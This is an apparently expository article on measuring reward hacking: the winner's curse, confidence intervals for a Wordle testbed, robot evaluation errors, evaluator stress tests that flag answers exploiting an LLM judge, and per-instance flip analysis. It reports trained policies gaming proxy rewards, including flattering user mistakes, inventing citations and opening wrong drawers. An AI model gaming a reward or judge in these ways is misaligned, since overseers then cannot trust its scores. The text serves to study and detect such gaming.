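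Roussel describes the first result as a case of the winner's curse. When someone tests several candidates and keeps those that pass a threshold, the scores of those kept tend to be exaggerated, because luck helped them pass. Suppose a policy has not changed, the standard error is 0.025, and the gate accepts any fall larger than 0.02. The policy has a 21% chance of passing, and if it passes, its measured fall will average 0.034. With five such policies and independent evaluations, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%.

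A significance test makes false passes rarer but doesn't remove the exaggeration. With the same standard error, a measured fall must reach 0.049 to be significant, so a true fall of 0.02 can pass only if it is measured at more than twice its actual size. The fix is to evaluate the chosen policy again on fresh instances, or with fresh attempts at the same instances if the list is closed, and report the second result.

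### How strong is HL5's result?

Roussel chose HL5's recipe from its teacher's scores, rather than rerunning HL's recipe until a run passed, and tested HL5 on shared words. The proxy reward clearly rose, since HL5 had the higher proxy score on 83% of the words. The 0.038 fall in the graded score is much less certain, because Roussel gives no confidence interval for it and HL5 has not been independently repeated.

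We can still work out roughly how uncertain the fall is. If lost games score zero, a policy with success rate $S$ and average graded score $G$ must have a variance of at least

$$G^2\,\frac{1-S}{S},$$

which is the variance if every win earns the same credit. This comes to 0.053 for the starting policy and 0.024 for HL5. If their results are independent, the difference on a word has a standard deviation of at least $\sqrt{0.077}$, or 0.277. Over 200 words, the standard error is 0.0196 and the 95% interval runs from −0.076 to 0.000. The result is right at the edge of significance.

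The true interval could be wider or narrower. Wins do not all earn the same credit, and the averages for the two policies suggest that each extra guess lowers the credit by about 0.16. If the credit for a win typically varies by that much, the interval widens to between −0.083 and +0.007. Pairing could narrow it again, since a correlation of about 0.3 between the two policies' scores on the same word would bring the upper end down to about zero. That correlation is plausible if some words are much harder than others, but randomness in the policies' guesses weakens it, and checking it would require the unpublished scores for individual words.

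Results from the neighbouring recipes make it more likely that HL5's fall is real. The student of the four-turn teacher showed almost no change in its repeats, while HL3, the student of the five-turn teacher, fell by 0.119, far more than chance would explain. HL5's recipe lay between these two, and so did its fall. A real effect that grows with the amount of farming would produce this pattern, but HL5's and HL3's recipes have each had only one independent run.

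An evaluation with this minimum spread would need about 420 games per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.038, and about 1,500 to have the same chance of detecting a fall of 0.02. The Wordle list has only 156 words, so even the 200 games must include at least 44 repeats, and games with the same word are not independent instances.

Because the list is short, a better design would have each policy play all 156 words three times, for 468 games per policy. Covering the entire list would eliminate data noise for claims about that list, leaving only the luck in the policies' guesses. Training HL5 again with several seeds would answer the separate question of whether the recipe reliably produces the pattern.

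### Errors that more data does not cure

More games would narrow HL5's interval, but some measurement errors do not shrink with more data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes two such errors from training a simulated 1.91-metre humanoid robot to walk and lift its legs.

The first divergence came from exploration noise, the random variation that reinforcement learning adds to a policy's actions so that it tries new things. During training, the robot's measured foot lift was 61% to 69% of the target. When Bora switched the noise off, the robot did not lift its foot at all. The noise had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass while the foot still carried much of the robot's weight. More training data would only have measured this tipping more precisely.

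Bora solved this by testing the policy without noise and counting the foot's height only when the foot pressed on the ground with less than one newton of force. Developers of language models shouldn't automatically remove noise from their tests too. People normally use those models with some randomness, so an evaluation without it would measure a different policy from the one they use.

The second error came from the balance test, which reset all the robots in a batch at the same moment and pushed them after a fixed time. Walking is a repeating cycle, so every robot received the push at nearly the same point in its stride. In one direction, a gentle push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 metres per second knocked over only 50%. The results also wrongly suggested that the robot was much weaker on one side.

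When Bora pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, the share of walking robots that fell rose with the strength of the push, as expected. Pooled over four directions, it went from 3% to 27%, 35% and then 47%. The difference between left and right disappeared.

A paired comparison would not have fixed this error. Two policies pushed two seconds after a reset may be at different points in their strides, so one could look steadier only because the push came at a better moment for it. The push times should vary between instances, and both policies can use the same list of times.

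Bora also found a mistake in how the test summarised its results. The program reported the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, but the result appeared to cover every direction. In another direction, 38% of the robots had fallen. These examples all come from one robot and one continuous training project, so they don't show how common such errors are. Biased judges cause a similar problem in language-model evaluations. If a judge overrates long answers, averaging thousands of its marks gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

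### Stress tests as an early warning

Many developers have a proxy reward but no graded score to compare it with. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) propose a less demanding check for them in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The check changes an answer's format and content separately and measures how far each change lowers the judge's score.

For each answer, a program makes five versions with a different layout, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. It makes five more by paraphrasing the text or extracting the main information while keeping the layout. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are the average drops in score, the test calculates

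$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}}}$$

and flags the answer if the result is above about 0.6. In one example, a well-organised summary had drops of 0.08 and 0.15, which gives 0.35, so the test passed it. The judge gave it 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9.

Akter and colleagues state that the formula's value always lies between 0 and 1, but their example of a repetitive answer full of headings has drops of 0.31 and −0.12, which gives 1.63. Even a slight preference for an answer's layout could also trigger a flag. A good judge should give a faithful paraphrase about the same score as the original, so the content drop would be close to zero.

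On 1,200 answers that people had labelled, the full detection system had a reported precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged answers that really were exploiting the judge) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of exploiting answers that the system flagged). These figures are identical to those for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge, the best of eight combinations of task and judge. Across all eight, average precision is about 72% and average recall about 76%.

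Precision also depends on how common exploitation is. About 17% of the labelled answers exploited the judge. If only 2% did, then with the reported false-alarm rate of 6.2%, the system would flag about 77 answers in every thousand, and only 16 of those would actually exploit the judge.

The paper reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for reinforcement learning in games and simulated robots. The same team had already published both figures in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). There, the figures were for a set of six detectors, none of which worked by changing format and content. Two of the six compared the proxy reward directly with the true objective, so the figures do not show what a developer could detect without measuring that objective.

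The language-model system has a similar limitation, because people must keep scoring answers for one of its parts to track how well the judge's scores agree with theirs. The stress test alone caught 76% of the cases that depended on format, but only 11% to 18% of cases in which the model confidently invented facts, made up citations or agreed with a user's mistakes. Tracking agreement with people caught 67% to 71% of those.

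In training runs with ten checkpoints, the system usually raised its first alarm three checkpoints before people noticed a decline. That could give a developer time to pause and collect human ratings. But an alarm shows only that a score depends heavily on presentation. To find out whether training made the work worse, the developer would still have to compare the quality of the starting and trained policies' answers to the same prompts.

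## What per-instance breakdowns show and averages hide

HL5's graded score was lower than the starting policy's on 35% of the 200 secret words, equal on 29% and higher on about 36%, according to *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*. HL5 did better about as often as it did worse, but its average score was 0.038 lower because its losses were larger than its gains.

The mean score fell by 0.038 across 200 words, or 7.6 points in total. Since about 72 scores rose and 70 fell, the average fall must have been about 0.11 points larger than the average rise.

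We would expect this from a policy that wins more often but more slowly. If lost games score zero, a newly solved word adds about 0.32, HL5's average for a win, while a newly lost one subtracts about 0.46, the starting policy's average. If the two policies' results on each word were independent, there would be about 61 newly solved words, 38 newly lost ones and 68 that both policies solved. To match the published shares, HL5 would have to be slower on about 32 of those 68 words and faster on only 11.

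Neither the average change nor the counts of instances that improved and got worse would be enough alone. Suppose a chat assistant's answers improve by 0.02 on 95 prompts and get worse by 0.5 on the other five. Improvements outnumber declines by 19 to 1, but the average falls by 0.006. The average would also fall by 0.006 if every answer got worse by that amount. Nobody would notice so small a change, but users might well notice five much worse answers. A developer can report four numbers to cover both: the share of instances that improved ($u$), their average rise ($r$), the share that got worse ($d$) and their average fall ($f$). The change in the average is then $ur - df$.

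### Failures that disappear in the average

An average can also hide instances that get worse. Abahana compared small language models' answers to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints, which gave 1,920 before-and-after pairs of answers. In 127 pairs, the proxy reward rose while the main judge's rating fell. Seven of the 12 training settings had at least one such pair, but the checkpoint averages showed divergence in only four of those seven.

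Two of the other three settings give stronger evidence than the third. They had divergence in 12 of 128 pairs and 19 of 256, while the third had it in only 1 of 128. The most striking case was in a run without a KL penalty. Between steps 600 and 1,000, the average proxy reward fell and the average rating rose, which is the opposite of divergence, yet 12 of the 64 prompts diverged.

Abahana also found that 38 of the 64 prompts diverged more than once, one of them five times, and concluded that the failures were concentrated on particular prompts.

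Luo and colleagues give a clearer example from the robot drawer experiment. For their second starting policy, training on Robometer's score raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. These two figures don't show whether the robot now opened the wrong drawer in situations where it used to open the right one, so the team compared each attempt before and after training. The table combines five training runs of 512 attempts each, and some entries are calculated from the published totals.

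| Before training | Success after | Wrong-object failure after | Other failure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 452 | 45 | 93 |
| Wrong-object failure | 50 | about 288 | about 87 |
| Other failure | 302 | 189 | about 1,054 |

Most new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had previously achieved little. Only 45 came from successes, and 50 attempts went the other way.

The team also trained five policies on Robometer's score multiplied by a classifier's estimate of success. With that reward, 422 failures that didn't involve the wrong object became successes, and 133 became wrong-object failures. Changes between success and wrong-object failure were no longer even, with 83 wrong-object failures becoming successes and only 19 successes becoming wrong-object failures.

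### One accuracy figure for two kinds of failure

Averages can hide faults in a reward model too. Luo and colleagues measured Robometer's accuracy by its AUROC, which here is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. The AUROC was 0.850 on the first starting policy's attempts, which most developers would consider good.

That figure is a mixture. Of the policy's 424 failures, 72 (17%) were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 for successes against other failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures, little better than a coin toss. Weighting the two by their shares gives the overall figure:

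$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Wrong-object failures have such a small weight that the overall figure hardly depends on them. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its AUROC would still have been 0.76. For the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but against wrong-object failures it was 0.372, so Robometer usually scored the wrong drawer above the right one.

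The split reveals the fault but poorly predicts what training will do. In the more limited form of training, where the robot learned only which noise pattern to use, the AUROC against wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.10 with the later change in those failures. The gap between the mean reward for wrong-object failures and the overall mean had a correlation of 0.80 with that change, because training makes an outcome more common when it earns a higher reward than the attempts it is compared with.

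Luo and colleagues connect the problem to hidden stratification, in which a model performs well overall but badly on an important subgroup that nobody has labelled separately. The term comes from a 2020 paper on medical imaging by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose customers give an old assistant 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and a new assistant 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. The new assistant scores higher on easy tasks (0.85 against 0.80) and on hard tasks (0.40 against 0.30), but lower overall (0.49 against 0.70).

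A paired evaluation avoids this reversal because both policies face the same mix of tasks, but differences in difficulty can still distort correlations across instances. Deng and colleagues tested whether robots that moved cleanly, without hitting other objects, were more likely to succeed. Easy scenes might produce both clean movement and success, even if the two were unrelated within any one scene. The team therefore ran 56 attempts on each of 256 scenes and compared successes with failures in the same scene. Depending on the task, successes were cleaner by 0.45 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so differences in difficulty between scenes did not explain the connection.

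### Flips without any change in the policy

The main objection to per-instance counts is that flips also happen by luck. Suppose the starting policy solves every word with probability 0.53 and plays the list of 200 words twice. The chance that it wins one game and loses the other is

$$2 \times 0.53 \times 0.47 \approx 0.50,$$

so the two runs disagree on about 100 words. About 50 words appear newly solved and 50 newly lost, although the policy is exactly the same. The 98 or so flips we would expect between HL5 and the starting policy are therefore no evidence in themselves that training changed anything.

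At this success rate, two runs of the same policy would disagree on at most about half the words on average. If the policy solved half the words with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.16, it would still win 53% of its games, but two runs would disagree on only about 45 words. A developer can't know how much a policy's results vary without running it more than once.

This objection applies to HL5's word-by-word results. Comparing a policy with itself would also give nearly equal shares of better and worse words, so the 35% doesn't identify words that HL5 plays badly. Many of those 70 games may have gone badly by chance. Even the starting policy's average graded score varied between evaluation set-ups by more than HL5's score fell, though the set-ups did not all use the same words.

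Comparing each type of flip with its reverse is a quick check for real change. If training changed nothing, the labels "before" and "after" would be arbitrary, and the two directions should be about equally common. In the drawer experiment, 302 other failures became successes, while 93 successes became other failures. Similarly, 189 other failures became wrong-object failures, while about 87 changed the other way. These differences are large enough to suggest a real change, but the exchange between successes and wrong-object failures, 45 against 50, looks like chance. All five runs share one set of 512 starting attempts, so the counts are less independent than they appear. The 95% interval for the rise in wrong-object failures, 0.8 to 6.8 points, accounts for this.

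Abahana's counts give much weaker evidence of divergence on the same check. The proxy reward rose while the rating fell in 127 pairs, and the reverse happened in 122. Both scores rose in 100 pairs and both fell in 99. Even in the setting with the most divergence, the counts were 37 and 30. The prompt-level results therefore show no clear tendency towards divergence, although some answers certainly got worse, such as the one that recommended "UberTax".

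An appendix to Abahana's paper tests whether the counts depend on how large a movement must be to count as a change. Ignoring movements of up to 0.1 reduces the 127 cases to 105, and a threshold of 0.2 reduces them to 86. This offers limited reassurance because the judge seems to have given mostly whole-number ratings. Thresholds this small mainly remove tiny changes in the proxy, while a random one-point shift in a rating still counts.

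The paper has only one rating per answer from each judge, so it can't directly measure how much a judge's ratings of the same answer vary. Its reference models happen to provide an indirect measure. In 94 of their 512 pairs (18%), exactly one of the two scores changed, and the checkpoint averages suggest it was the judge's rating. The judge most likely rated the same answer twice and gave different numbers. If half of such changes are downward and the proxy rises half the time, judge noise alone would make about 4.6% of pairs look like divergence. The actual rate in the other settings was 9.0%.

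Chance could also explain the apparent concentration on certain prompts. If we scattered 127 cases at random over 64 prompts, about 39 prompts would receive two or more, and one receiving five would be unsurprising.

Abahana's early-warning model has a similar problem. It predicted which prompts would diverge next with an AUROC of 0.821. The strongest predictor of divergence was a high previous rating from the main judge, and a low previous proxy reward also predicted it. Regression to the mean would produce both patterns, because unusually high scores tend to be followed by lower ones and unusually low scores by higher ones.

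### Separating real changes from luck

The most direct remedy is to run each policy twice on every instance. Let $D_0$ be the share of instances on which two runs of the starting policy disagree, $D_1$ the same share for the trained policy, and $D_{01}$ the share on which one run of each disagree. If the starting policy solves instance $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the trained policy with probability $q_i$, and the runs are independent, then on average

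$$D_{01} - \frac{D_0 + D_1}{2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - p_i)^2.$$

The left side is the disagreement beyond what luck produces, and the right side measures how much the policies' true chances differ. Suppose two attempts by the starting policy disagree on 40% of words, two attempts by the trained policy disagree on 36%, and one attempt from each disagree on 42%. The excess over the 38% average for a single policy is 4 percentage points, so the chance of solving a word has typically changed by about 0.2, the square root of 0.04, though the overall success rate might not have moved. With only 200 words, each of these shares has a margin of error of about seven points, so detecting a 4-point excess would take many more words or attempts.

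Identifying which instances changed is even harder. Deng's 56 attempts per scene add up to 14,336 per task, but a success rate from 56 attempts can still be off by 13 points either way. That is precise enough to tell easy scenes from hard ones, but not to detect a small decline in one scene.

Correct guesses also cause false flips on multiple-choice tests. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting as the share of questions a model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards. They then subtracted the flips expected from guessing.

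Their correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. Wrong guesses are then $k-1$ times as common as lucky ones, so a model with accuracy $a$ gets $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. A lucky guess before training and a wrong answer afterwards looks like forgetting, and if the guesses are independent, the expected share is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}).$$

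Adjusted forgetting is the observed share minus $F_{\text{chance}}$, or zero if that is negative. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with 10% of answers changing from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The correction is 2 points, so adjusted forgetting is 8%. The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its formula. The correction for newly correct answers is the same size, so subtracting both doesn't alter the net change.

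Harmon and colleagues applied this per-question analysis to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models usually forgot less. But the averages often hid many gains and losses. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, left Llama 3.1 8B's overall score almost unchanged because the model lost 10.8% of questions and gained 11.4%. On maths it gained 19.3% and lost 7.3%. On culture it lost 25.3% and gained only 3.9%, though that category contained just two tests, on sports and films.

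A model can be marked wrong on a question it used to get right even though it still knows the answer. Some models trained on code, for example, put their answers inside a Python program, which made the answers hard to extract for marking.

The correction also removes only the luck of guessing among listed options, not the randomness in how a model works through a problem. With Wordle's 156 possible words, it would subtract about a tenth of a percentage point, even though an unchanged policy might lose a quarter of the words in a second run. Harmon and colleagues believe that INTELLECT-2's latest training barely changed it, so its losses of 1.3% of questions and gains of 1.4% give a rough idea of the remaining noise. Losses of around 10% are therefore probably mostly real, though INTELLECT-2 was more accurate than the smaller models and probably had fewer questions that it could get right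 in one run and wrong in the next.

Searching through subgroups adds a further risk of false alarms. If a developer checks 20 unrelated groups of prompts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. If a policy seems to have become worse at a group such as words with double letters, that group needs a fresh test, just as a policy picked from several candidates does. The unchanged policy that seemed to lose 50 words would win about half of them if it played them again.

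### More success in one try, fewer problems solved in many

Repeated attempts can also expose a loss that does not appear in the ordinary success rate. Pass@$k$ is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 30% to 45%, but its pass@20 falls from about 94% to 50%.

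Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025 for six methods of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), they argued that the training made models better at producing solutions they could already find, without adding new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives much the same explanation as the two-problem example, that training raises the chance of solving some problems towards certainty and lowers it for others.

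Later work disputes the claim that models learn nothing new in training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but as training continued, losses elsewhere increasingly offset these gains.

A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the unchanged model would solve some "unsolvable" problems by luck if it tried again. Luck less easily explains the same paper's finding that pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's after training only on problems where all eight sampled attempts had failed.

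*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. At large $k$, almost every problem with a reasonable chance of success gets solved, so the comparison between the starting model and the trained one depends on the hardest problems. The paper proves that the starting model must overtake the trained one if training reduces success across a sufficiently dense range of very hard problems, but need not if the losses don't reach those problems.

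Correct final answers can also overstate a model's ability when it gets many attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer by luck on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of reaching it at least once in 256 attempts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* cites an argument by Wen and others that RLVR makes a model's reasoning more valid, an improvement that checking only the final answer would not measure.

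The loss matters little to someone who takes the first answer, but it matters more for a system that generates hundreds of solutions and uses a checker to find one that works. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many problems the starting model solved and the trained model lost. The paper's own training method tries to protect problems that the starting model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from not losing those problems, but the average single-attempt success rate had hidden this. The method identifies them from a limited number of attempts, so it can protect the wrong ones by chance.
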